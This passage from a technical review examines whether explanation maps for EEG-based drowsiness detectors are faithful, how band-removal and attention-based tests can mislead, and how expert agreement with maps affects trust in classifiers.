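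Even the better methods produced some bad maps. On the driving data, the correlations for individual examples stayed between 0.8 and 1. For imagined movements, they ranged from 0.6 to 1 with one network and from 0.2 to 0.8 with the other. In one case, both networks misclassified the same example and their maps looked alike, so an expert who saw only the maps would have had no reason to trust one more than the other. For the first network, deleting the highlighted 7% of the data cut the probability of its prediction from 0.5 to 0. For the second, deleting the electrode marked as most important raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.98.

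Cui and colleagues recommend testing each map separately, printing the results beside it, and rejecting maps that fail. Their main drowsiness example shows why these results also need a baseline. The network gave a probability of 1.0 that a driver was drowsy, and the map highlighted alpha spindles. When the researchers deleted the highlighted parts, the probability fell to 0.28. But those parts made up 28% of the recording, and the researchers don't report the effect of deleting a random 28% for this example. They had also set a threshold by hand and smoothed the map, because the raw version was too noisy to read. These changes make a map clearer, but if a researcher adjusts the settings until spindles appear, the map partly reflects the researcher's expectations.

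The same paper gives a possible reason for the poor results on driver 2 in the previous section. The standard cleaning had removed eye blinks, which are a sign of wakefulness, and the researchers report that this lowered accuracy on "Subject 2" by about 0.3. If Subject 2 is driver 2, as the shared data suggest, the cleaning may have caused some of the errors attributed to wrong labels. This explanation is less likely for networks that used only the electrode at the back of the head, where blinks are weak. Cui and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide separately for each kind of artefact whether to remove it.

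### Several methods on one network

If different methods agree, their shared result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* trained a network on EEG recordings from 70 people with depression and 70 healthy people, and applied five methods to it. Two used gradients (integrated gradients and Grad-CAM), two disturbed the input (occlusion and permutation), and one, DeepSHAP, estimated each input's contribution with a technique from game theory. The gradient methods largely agreed with the disturbance methods about which electrodes mattered, while DeepSHAP's results differed noticeably.

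DeepSHAP was the outlier, but without a planted answer, nobody can tell whether the majority was right. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, the most accurate method in the Houston simulations, while Grad-CAM had known weaknesses there. The study compared electrodes, not frequency bands, so its methods might agree more or less about theta and alpha. The researchers call the work exploratory.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are closely related. In networks whose only nonlinear step sets negative values to zero, input × gradient and the standard form of layer-wise relevance propagation are mathematically equivalent or nearly so. One of the two networks in the 2023 comparison was of this kind, as was the Houston network, so the good results for both methods there count as little more than one success.

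### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known debate about attention weights as explanations began in research on text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examined networks that assign an attention weight to each word. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing individual words. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, Jain and Wallace often found other weights that emphasised quite different words but produced almost the same output. They concluded that one can't present the original weights as the reason for the output.

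Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an output can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes all its weights from one set of parameters. They proposed tests that involve training. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and trained the rest of the network. On some datasets accuracy barely fell, so the learned weights could not have explained much there. In another, they trained complete networks to make similar predictions with very different attention weights. They partly succeeded, but these weights were less useful than the originals in a simpler network.

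The two papers disagree less about practice than their titles suggest, since both imply that researchers have to test whether attention weights matter in a particular network before using them to explain it. EEG researchers still differ on how much to rely on these weights. *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification* (Goerttler, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) lists self-attention among the existing ways to explain which inputs matter, while Širca and colleagues relied mainly on other methods. The test with equal weights would suit the sleep-staging network of Dip and colleagues, whose attention fell on sleep spindles. If the network were almost as accurate with equal weights, its attention to spindles would explain little of its success.

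### Why maps can favour slow rhythms

The methods that did best in both comparisons multiply by the input in some way, which is a problem for EEG because slow waves are usually much larger than fast ones. Most of the relevance in a map can therefore fall in the low frequency bands even if the network is no more sensitive to them than to higher ones.

In an invented example, a network gives every band the same weight and adds up the sizes of the waves, in microvolts (µV).

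| Band | Wave size, drowsy recording | Wave size, typical alert recording | Share of relevance, compared with silence | Share of relevance, compared with alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 20 µV | 20 µV | 40% | 0% |
| Theta | 14 µV | 10 µV | 28% | 67% |
| Alpha | 12 µV | 10 µV | 24% | 33% |
| Beta | 4 µV | 4 µV | 8% | 0% |

When relevance is measured against a silent recording, 92% of it falls below 13 Hz. A network with random weights would give much the same shares on average. If the network responded to power, which is the square of wave size, delta's share would rise to 53% and beta's would fall to 2%. The map correctly shows what makes up the output, and it would probably please an expert who expects slow rhythms to matter, but it is not evidence that the network learned in training to detect them.

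The simplest control is to recompute the band shares after scrambling the weights and count only the difference as learned. Researchers need to compare the band shares, not just the raw maps, because scrambling reverses the sign of many contributions. Two raw maps can be completely uncorrelated even though their band shares, which add up the sizes of the contributions, are almost identical. A method can therefore pass the scrambling test in the Houston study and still have this bias.

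Another control uses alert EEG instead of silence as the reference, which DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both allow. In the table, delta then receives no attribution because it is equally large in both states. The researchers should compare the drowsy recording with many alert recordings one at a time and average the resulting maps. If they average the alert recordings first, the waves largely cancel because their peaks fall at different moments, and the reference becomes nearly silent again.

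A third approach uses the network's weights alone. Goerttler and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the filters in a network's first layer and averaged the results to measure how strongly the filters respond to each frequency. This calculation doesn't multiply by the recording, so large delta waves can't inflate it directly. Random filters have a roughly flat spectrum on average, so a clear peak probably comes from training.

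They compared this filter spectrum with the information in the data, which they measured at each frequency as the difference in average signal strength between sleep stages divided by the variation within a stage. They did this for two networks on recordings of 10 and 20 people. The filters broadly followed the information in the data in delta, theta and alpha. In one dataset, for example, both peaked in alpha. The two diverged in beta and gamma, but the filters looked similar across datasets. The researchers suggest that the networks use these frequencies to capture the shapes of waves.

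This is better evidence that networks learn to use slow rhythms than a map that multiplies by the input, but it covers only the first layer. The average counts all filters equally, though later layers may ignore some and rely heavily on others. One of the networks could only distinguish frequencies 2 Hz apart, which leaves about six points between 0.5 and 12 Hz. The researchers warn that correlations based on so few points may be unreliable. *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* says that networks with long first-layer filters that people can inspect show great promise, but are often shallower and slightly less accurate.

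### Does self-attention suppress fast rhythms?

The bias may also come from the network itself. In *SEBSFormer* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Tu and Xu argue that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter on EEG, letting slow changes through and weakening fast ones. If so, a faithful map would favour low frequencies whatever the task, because of the network's design.

Their argument is that each output of attention is a weighted average, and averaging smooths. Suppose a series alternates between +1 and −1, and attention gives 0.6 to each piece and 0.2 to each of its neighbours. A piece with the value +1 becomes 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. After three rounds the alternation has shrunk to 0.008 of its original size, while a series that changes slowly has hardly moved. In general, if *A* is the table of attention weights and *L* the number of layers, they state that

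size of the fast part of Aᴸx ≤ ρᴸ × size of the fast part of x,

where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on *A*. The fast part therefore shrinks exponentially with depth.

The proof assumes that every layer uses the same attention weights and that fast frequencies roughly match the patterns that repeated averaging removes. It also leaves out other parts of a transformer, most importantly the connections that normally add each layer's input back to its output, which let fast changes bypass the averaging.

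The result is also weak evidence about beta and gamma in networks that cut the EEG into longer pieces. Zhang and colleagues use one-second pieces, and their network turns each piece into a list of features before it applies attention. A 20 Hz rhythm fits inside a single piece, so the features can record it before any averaging. Attention then smooths the changes from one piece to the next, and the fastest change that one-second pieces can represent is one cycle every two seconds. The researchers added a module to restore the fast changes, and removing the module lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) slightly, by between 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points on three datasets. They didn't measure how much of each EEG band survived in an ordinary transformer.

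Researchers can test their design by adding beta bursts to recordings and training the network to detect them. If the network fails while one without attention succeeds, the design may well be suppressing fast rhythms. If the network with attention succeeds, a low share of beta on real recordings is more likely to reflect the task or the data.

Some recent evidence points in the opposite direction. Lee, Chandra and Hansen (2026), in *Differential Attention Unlocks Complementary EEG-Speech Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise emotions from EEG and speech together, using datasets of 11 and 42 people. They compared ordinary attention with differential attention, which computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other to cancel noise common to both. They filtered one frequency band at a time out of the test recordings, without retraining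 the networks, and measured the fall in balanced accuracy as a percentage of its original value.

| Band removed | Dataset | Ordinary attention | Differential attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta or gamma | 11 people | 15.5–21.1% | 7.2–9.1% |
| Beta or gamma | 42 people | 14.8–20.6% | 6.6–8.8% |
| Theta or alpha | 11 people | at most 0.5% | 4.8–6.0% |
| Theta or alpha | 42 people | at most 0.5% | 4.9–6.1% |

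The network with ordinary attention depended almost entirely on the fast bands that it should lose according to the low-pass argument. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because the network's first layers are convolutions, which can capture fast rhythms before the signal reaches the attention layers. But it shows that knowing a network has attention isn't enough to predict which frequency bands it uses.

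Lee and colleagues interpret the dependence on beta and gamma as a sign that ordinary attention relies on noise, because muscle activity heavily contaminates EEG above about 20 Hz. This is plausible, especially for the larger dataset, in which people were speaking aloud and moving their jaws. However, earlier work had also found beta and gamma to be the most useful bands for recognising emotions. Removing a whole band removes both brain and muscle activity, so the test can't show which the network used.

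### How removal can mislead

Results in the same study suggest that such drops need careful interpretation. On the smaller dataset, the combined network with ordinary attention had a balanced accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 60.3% for a network trained on speech alone, so the EEG added about 5 percentage points. A relative drop of 21.1% takes the combined network down to about 52%, well below the speech-only network. On the larger dataset, the largest drop takes it from 75.6% to about 60%, compared with 64.2% for speech alone.

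Removing one EEG band from the trained network thus reduced performance more than training without any EEG. The network had learned to combine two sources but had not been trained on inputs where one of them was altered. The drop measures how badly this particular network handles the altered signal, so it can greatly overstate how much useful information the band contained.

*Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* warns more generally that disturbed data can make explanations less faithful. Rescaling can add to this problem, and many teams standardise each recording to the same overall size before the network receives it. If a team removes delta from the drowsy recording in the invented example and then standardises it, every remaining wave grows by about 46%. The output of a network that uses only theta would then change, and the team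 would wrongly conclude that delta mattered. The team can avoid this by standardising before removing the band and not rescaling afterwards.

Setting readings to zero can also distort the recording. If a 20 µV wave drops abruptly to zero, the sudden step adds energy at every frequency, including the fast beta band. Earlier maps suggested that drowsiness networks treat fast activity as a sign of alertness, so deleting any part of a drowsy recording could lower the "drowsy" probability and make almost any map look faithful. Cui and colleagues reduced this risk in their sensitivity test by removing short continuous stretches instead of scattered readings, but their deletion test removed individual readings in order of relevance.

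A good control is to delete random stretches of the same number and length as the highlighted ones, and count only the extra drop that deleting the highlighted ones causes. Researchers should also run the test on alert and drowsy examples separately. If deletions push both towards "alert", the network is probably reacting to the edges of the deleted stretches. Fading the signal out gradually softens those edges, and replacing a stretch with ordinary EEG from the same person also avoids leaving a flat gap.

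Retraining the network without the band removes the problem of unfamiliar signals, because the new network is trained only on signals that lack the band. But the test then measures how well a new network can do without the band, rather than how much the original network used it. If a drowsiness network loses no accuracy after retraining without theta, the other bands contain enough information to replace it, though the original network may still have relied on theta for every decision.

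## What a match does and does not prove

Suppose a drowsiness detector's relevance map has passed the tests in the previous section, so it probably shows what the network uses. Suppose also that most of the relevance falls in the theta and alpha bands, and the experts approve. How much their approval should count depends on how many bad detectors they would also have approved, and none of the drowsiness studies described so far measured that.

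### The check as a diagnostic test

A doctor who sees a positive test result has to ask how often healthy people test positive too, and the same reasoning works for detectors. Call a detector sound if it recognises drowsiness in new drivers and new conditions, and unsound if it relies on a shortcut that will fail there. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a detector is sound once it has passed the check:

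P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) P(sound) / [P(pass | sound) P(sound) + P(pass | unsound) P(unsound)].

In an invented example, a company has 200 candidate detectors, of which 100 are sound. Experts approve 90 of the sound detectors and 60 of the unsound ones. Of the 150 they approve, 90 are sound, so approval raises the probability that a detector is sound from 0.50 to only 0.60. Of the 50 they reject, 10 are sound, so rejection lowers the probability to 0.20.

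If the experts approve only 10 of the unsound detectors, a pass raises the probability that a detector is sound to 0.90. The experts are no better at recognising sound detectors, and the whole improvement comes from rejecting more unsound ones. A check is therefore useful only to the extent that it rejects unsound models.

| Sound detectors that pass | Unsound detectors that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
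|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

The probability that a model is sound after a pass also depends on what share of the candidates are sound. A pass multiplies the odds of soundness by P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound), which is 1.5 in the first row and 9 in the second. If only 20% of the candidates are sound, a pass in the first row raises the probability only to 0.27.

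Whether 0.60 is enough depends on how the harm from a bad detector in a car compares with the benefit of a good one. If the harm is more than 1.5 times the benefit, the company shouldn't install a detector on this evidence.

To estimate what share of unsound detectors pass the experts' check, a team can build some on purpose by planting shortcuts in the training data. These detectors need to score well on the usual accuracy test, because nobody would inspect one that didn't. If 12 out of 20 pass the experts' check, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. A pass would then raise the probability of soundness to between 0.54 and 0.70.

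A second panel's review of the same table of band relevance helps less than it seems, because a shortcut in the alpha band will fool both panels. Two passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would bring the probability to 0.69 only if the panels' mistakes were independent.

### Shortcuts inside the expected bands

If a detector treats muscle activity as a sign of alertness, it assigns relevance to the beta band, where experts can notice it. Other shortcuts place relevance where experts expect it, so the check can miss them. Nobody seems to have measured how often drowsiness networks rely on these shortcuts, but each could plausibly occur in the training data.

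Closing the eyes raises alpha activity even in an alert person. A network trained on eyelid-closure labels, like those of Yip and colleagues, could therefore fit them by recognising closed eyes, and a faithful attention map would show the alpha activity that experts expect. Researchers can test for this by recording rested people who close their eyes for a minute without getting sleepy. If the detector classifies them as drowsy, it has learned to detect closed eyes. Such a detector would still be useful, since a driver whose eyes stay closed for several seconds needs an alarm anyway. But a camera could do that job, and the detector might miss someone who is nodding off with open eyes.

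Sweat changes the voltage between skin and electrode and produces slow waves, mostly below 1 Hz. These fall in or below the delta band, so they help a detector pass the experts' check only if the experts accept delta as a sign of drowsiness. Many would, since delta rose in most of the driving studies that found a change. If the simulator cabin warms up while the driver tires, sweat will predict the label. In the network of Cui and colleagues, slow drift counted towards "alert" instead, so whether it counts towards "drowsy" or "alert" may depend on the recordings.

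In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe a test that would work here. They took images that a network had not assigned to a certain class, added a mark such as a hospital tag, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They treated a network as reliant on the mark if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as not reliant on it if it switched less than 10% of the time. A drowsiness team could take recordings that its detector correctly classifies as alert, add slow waves recorded from a sweating but alert person, and count how many the detector then classifies as drowsy.

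The reverse test removes the legitimate evidence and keeps the rest. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid parts of medical images to see whether networks could still classify them. For EEG, a team could separate each recording into brain activity and artefacts and give the detector only the artefacts. If the detector can still distinguish drowsy from alert, it doesn't need the brain activity.

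People tend to get drowsier during a long, dull drive, so most drowsy examples will come from its later part. Drying electrode gel, a slipping cap and anything else that changes over the two hours will then also predict the label. Even theta activity that does come from the brain may reflect only how long someone has been bored.

The best test reverses the usual order, so that the drowsy drive comes first. Volunteers arrive after a night without sleep, drive, take a nap and drive again, and the researchers see whether the detector's output follows sleepiness or elapsed time. With existing recordings, a team can compare alert and drowsy examples from the same five minutes. Accuracy will probably fall even for a sound detector, because neighbouring examples are more alike, so the team should check how much a simple theta classifier's accuracy falls on the same pairs.

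Tests like these can raise the probability that a detector is sound, given that it passed the experts' check. Suppose 30 of the 60 unsound detectors that passed rely on closed eyes. The test with rested volunteers rejects all 30, along with five sound detectors. Of the 115 that remain, 85 are sound, so the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

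Each of those tests works only if somebody has already thought of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who haven't. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

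The unwarned group gave the shortcut classifiers a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, the median was still 3 with relevance maps. It fell to 2 only with an explanation that scored the network's use of named concepts.

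The maps also often highlighted the hospital tag in networks that Adebayo and colleagues had confirmed did not use it. And the methods were poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. An EEG shortcut spread thinly over every band might be just as hard to see, though Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to time series.

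Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain the information needed to detect a shortcut, but people can't see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. They planted three shortcuts in simple images of shapes and, for each one, trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and judged those of the remaining 30. It was right 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the shortcut and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

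This is good evidence that the explanations contain the information. It is weaker evidence about unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from labelled explanations of networks that had the same shortcut it was meant to find. Experts checking an unfamiliar drowsiness detector have no such examples unless someone builds them.

Pooling many explanations may help people see more. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognise five sounds. In the training clips, one of these sounds always occurred with a second sound, such as laughter with applause. The researchers then kept only the most relevant tenth of each of 30 clips, had six audio-language models describe what remained, and looked for recurring descriptions.

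They also ran each network on clips without the second sound. Each score below is the mean of the network's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target | Second sound | Score with it | Score without it | Recurring descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
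| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four networks had learned the shortcut, and the descriptions clearly revealed it in three. For birds, the descriptions gave only the vague "continuous sound". The dog network did not use the clock, so a model doesn't always learn a shortcut that is in its data.

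All four shortcut networks also produced a description of the expected sound. An expert who checked only whether the car network used engine sounds would have approved it despite its shortcut. A drowsiness detector can likewise use both genuine theta activity and a shortcut, and its attention map will correctly show the theta.

Three out of four is encouraging, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The method also gave odd descriptions for networks trained without the planted sounds, such as "beep" and "explosion" for applause. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to the language models misidentifying sounds and "beep" to music cut off abruptly. An expert who rejected every network with an unexpected description would have rejected the applause network, perhaps wrongly.

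### Sound detectors that fail

In the first row of the table of pass rates, one in ten sound detectors fails the check. More will fail if the experts' expectation is incomplete. If only 60% of sound detectors pass, and 60% of unsound ones do too, the experts' verdict provides no information about whether a detector is sound.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a measure that rewards plausibility gives a bad score to an accurate explanation of a model that works in an unexpected way. A drowsiness detector, for example, could rely on a real fall in beta and still break the invented rule that limits beta to 15%. It could also rely on the shift in the EEG's broad background after a night without sleep, which isn't confined to theta and alpha.

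A strict panel can still be useful. In the last row of the table, the experts reject 40% of sound detectors, but a detector that passes still has a 0.86 probability of being sound. Of the 130 detectors they reject, 40 were sound. A company with plenty of candidates may accept that loss, but a research group that has spent three years on one network probably won't, and it will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the mismatch.

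The group would do better to derive predictions from its explanation and test them. If the detector uses a fall in the brain's own beta rhythm, it should stay accurate when muscle activity is removed. It should also work with different electrodes, in another laboratory and on drivers whose drowsy stretches come early. Better accuracy on the original recordings would not support the explanation, because a shortcut raises that too. For example, for four of the five sounds that Bolaños and colleagues used, the network trained with the second sound scored higher on test clips like those it was trained on than the network trained without it.

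### Does a good explanation mean a correct verdict?

Even a sound detector makes mistakes, and evidence from medical imaging suggests that experts may not be able to spot them by checking the attention map. Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI stands for explainable AI) that in their earlier work on brain tumours and knee injuries, experts' agreement with the maps did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. In another of their studies, on grading brain tumours, agreement correlated with the quality of the network's predictions at around 0.3 to 0.4 across 16 map-making methods. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation, so even there a convincing map was weak evidence about the prediction for an individual patient.

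In *Beyond Output-Space Calibration*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) tried to predict whether each of a trained classifier's verdicts was right, partly from the signal's frequencies. They left the classifier unchanged and fitted a small model that uses the classifier's confidence and 20 numbers computed from the signal's spectrum, including the energy in eight bands and how much of the spectrum lies in a few peaks. They tested it on eight datasets and eight types of network.

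The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It reportedly rose from 0.693 with the classifier's confidence alone to 0.779, and to 0.786 when a check on held-out data determined where to use the spectrum. These results don't fit the breakdown by type of network, where the average falls from 0.693 to 0.680. The best type reaches only 0.733, so 0.779 can't be an average across types. The breakdown by dataset looks better, with gains on six of the eight.

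One of those six, SelfRegulationSCP1, consists of EEG. Its score rose from 0.567 to 0.671, but temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant, also reached 0.671. On the same data, the small model ranked the importance of the bands poorly. Removing the bands it ranked highest tended to lower its estimate less than removing others (a correlation of −0.5).

More importantly, the 20 numbers describe the recording, not the network's relevance, so they have the same limitation as map B in the background section. They might be useful in a car for showing that a recording is unusual and the network's classification of it therefore doubtful, but they can't show that a network that relies on the expected bands is right more often. To test that, Cenacchi and colleagues would have to replace the energy in each band with the network's relevance in that band and see whether the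 prediction improves.

### A useful filter or a bad measure of quality?

Researchers who propose new explanation methods often judge them by how well the explanations agree with experts. Jin and colleagues cite a review in which this was the most common criterion, used by 68 of the 181 papers with a numerical evaluation, but they recommend against it.

In favour of expert checks, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, argues that clinicians can check a model's decisions and find possible errors by judging how plausible its explanation is. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding which features are legitimate ultimately takes domain expertise. Agreement with experts is also useful as a filter, because a failure in the first example cut the odds of soundness to a quarter, and looking at a map takes far less work than recording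 new drivers.

Expert checks work as a filter only if they catch problems, and the unwarned participants in the dog-breed study caught very few. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of chest X-rays in which only two of six methods responded strongly to a planted shortcut. Agreement between experts and a model's attention can therefore justify moving on to the next test, but can't replace it.

The main argument against relying on these checks is that a model can give a wrong verdict with a convincing map, which Jin and colleagues call a misleading explanation. They argue that people accept a verdict more readily when its explanation seems plausible, and found some support for this among neurosurgeons. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the verdict is right, people will accept wrong verdicts as readily as right ones.

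A person who is equally likely to accept an AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong provably can't do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and a technician 70%, and she accepts 60% of its verdicts regardless of whether they are right. Together they get 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76% right, which is worse than the detector alone. If attention maps help her accept 90% of the right verdicts and only 50% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 verdicts she accepts 72 right ones and 10 wrong ones. She judges the other 18 herself and gets about 13 of them right, so together they reach about 85%.

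The proof does not show whether experts' judgements of maps separate right verdicts from wrong ones; only an experiment can settle that. Jin and colleagues accept that agreement can serve as an intermediate step where it tracks something useful, such as errors or bias. They found that, across 16 methods, those with higher average agreement produced more misleading explanations, but this is weaker evidence against agreement than it first appears. An explanation counts as misleading only if agreement is high, so some of that link follows from the definition. A method that raised agreement for every verdict, right or wrong, would also produce more misleading explanations.

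Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to pursuing plausibility and consider it an ethical issue. People ask for an explanation to understand a decision, but designing a system to be plausible means designing it to persuade them of that decision.

This objection applies fully to a team that has one network and picks whichever method gives the most convincing map, because the network stays the same and a better match adds no information about it. It applies much less to a team that chooses and tests one method before comparing several networks, since differences between the maps then come from the networks. Jin and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and accept that training a network to agree with experts may help it learn better features. A drowsiness team can easily slip from the second practice into the first. If it tries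 five methods on its detector and publishes the map that highlights theta activity most, it has chosen the map because it is persuasive, even if all five methods had passed the faithfulness tests.

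## Experiments that vary agreement with the expert

Choosing the most convincing map does harm only if a convincing map makes experts more willing to approve a model. The best test is to vary how well the map matches expert knowledge while keeping the model the same. This is hard with working networks, because a different map usually comes from a different network or method. Several teams have therefore drawn maps by hand for classifiers that did not exist. None of these experiments used EEG, but they show how people with specialist knowledge react when a map matches what they know.

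### Invented maps for doctors and students

Han and colleagues recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. The participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. They judged four classifiers in each of three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

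For each classifier, participants first sorted an image themselves, then saw it with some regions highlighted and an "F-score" for faithfulness between 0 and 1. The F-score is the share of slightly altered versions of the image for which the simple model behind the map gives about the same output as the classifier. The researchers drew the highlights in a graphics program, clearly on the relevant part of the image or clearly elsewhere, and made up F-scores that were extremely high or low (such as 0.95 or 0.05). Each task had one image for each of the four combinations of highlight placement and F-score. The researchers told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate and that each image involved a different one. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2).

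The butterfly tasks let the researchers create experts. They taught the students, but not the doctors, that male monarchs have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins, so the students were the experts at telling male monarchs from females. They taught both groups to recognise viceroys, so they expected no difference between the groups in that task. They taught neither group about X-rays, on which the doctors were already experts. If knowledge of the task matters most, doctors should respond to X-ray maps much as the taught students respond to maps of male and female butterflies.

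| Average change in trust | X-rays: doctors (experts) | X-rays: students | Butterfly sex: students (experts) | Butterfly sex: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map matches, high F-score | +1.81 | +0.23 | +1.50 | −0.10 |
| Map matches, low F-score | +1.11 | 0.00 | +1.05 | +0.25 |
| High F-score, map matches | +0.82 | +0.32 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| High F-score, map doesn't match | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.80 |

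The first two rows compare a matching map with a mismatching one, and the last two compare a high F-score with a low one. An effect of 1.81 is almost as large as the distance from "neutral" to a full recommendation. The doctors relied heavily on the match when they judged X-rays but hardly at all when they judged butterfly sex, and the students did the reverse. In the species task, where everyone was an expert, a match raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points in both groups.

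This reversal is the best feature of the study because the many differences between doctors and computer science students can't explain why the same doctors used the match in one task and ignored it in another. A little teaching made students behave like specialists. It may have worked partly as a hint, since people who have just learned about black spots will reasonably assume they should look for them. But a hint can't explain the X-ray result, because the doctors received no such lesson.

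### How far the doctors' trust was misplaced

A map with a low F-score gives almost no information about the classifier, so a careful judge should rate it the same whether or not it matches. The doctors rated the matching one 1.11 points higher, which is the study's clearest sign of misplaced trust. A faithful map that doesn't match is evidence that the classifier relies on the wrong features. It should therefore lower trust more than an unfaithful map that doesn't match, but the doctors rated the two almost the same.

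The doctors probably gave faithfulness some weight, at least when the map also matched, although the 0.82-point effect of a high F-score was not statistically significant. The test statistic for this effect implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3 points. Han and colleagues ran 36 statistical tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36. They give the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014, which the effect's p-value of 0.0026 narrowly misses. The paper marks the 1.11-point effect as significant, though its p-value of about 0.00025 passes only the correct threshold. This suggests that the researchers used the right figure in the analysis and misstated it in the text.

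The paper's claim that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness has less support. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging the sex of butterflies. On X-rays, the students barely responded to anything.

The reporting also has two problems. The test statistics for the doctors' two agreement effects on X-rays (5.78 and 4.5) are identical to those for one group in the species task, though the average effects differ. One pair is probably a copying error. The paper also states that the analysis kept only laypeople who classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong one time in 16, so this rule should have left one or two of the 22 students. The reported averages for X-rays fit a group of 22, so the researchers probably applied a different rule. Neither problem threatens the main result, since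 a match also raised experts' trust significantly in both butterfly tasks.

The design may exaggerate how much more agreement matters than faithfulness. Participants could see the match in a picture, but they saw faithfulness only as a number whose meaning they had learned a few minutes earlier. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats". Doctors might have given faithfulness more weight if they had watched a deletion test instead. Each combination also appeared on only one image per task, so an easier X-ray could have shifted the ratings.

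The experiment measured willingness to recommend a model but used no real model that could be right or wrong, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated. Ratings also don't show what people would do with a model's outputs. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with invented cases, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

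Han and colleagues' experiment seems to have no published replication. It had only about 20 people in each group, so a replication would be valuable, particularly with specialists other than doctors.

### Does a match raise trust, or does a mismatch lower it?

Han and colleagues always showed a map, so we can't tell from their results whether matches raised experts' trust or mismatches lowered it. If matches raise trust, showing maps could lead experts to approve bad drowsiness detectors. If only mismatches have an effect, the main risk is that experts reject good detectors with unusual maps.

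In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures of cats and dogs that an imaginary classifier had labelled with 95% or 70% accuracy. One group saw only the labels. A second group also saw highlights on distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw highlights on the background or on patches of fur. The researchers had tested the highlights on 14 people and dropped or revised any that fewer than 80% of them judged as intended.

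Participants then predicted which of 50 new, unlabeled pictures the classifier would get right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen meaningless highlights predicted significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, and their accuracy estimates were significantly lower than those of the group without maps. Meaningful highlights made no clear difference compared with no map.

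This suggests that a mismatch reduces trust while a match adds little. But each combination of map and accuracy had only ten participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. Participants also had little need for reassurance, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog and so could judge the classifier from its answers. Specialists judging a drowsiness detector often can't tell from three seconds of EEG whether its output is right, so a matching map might influence them more.

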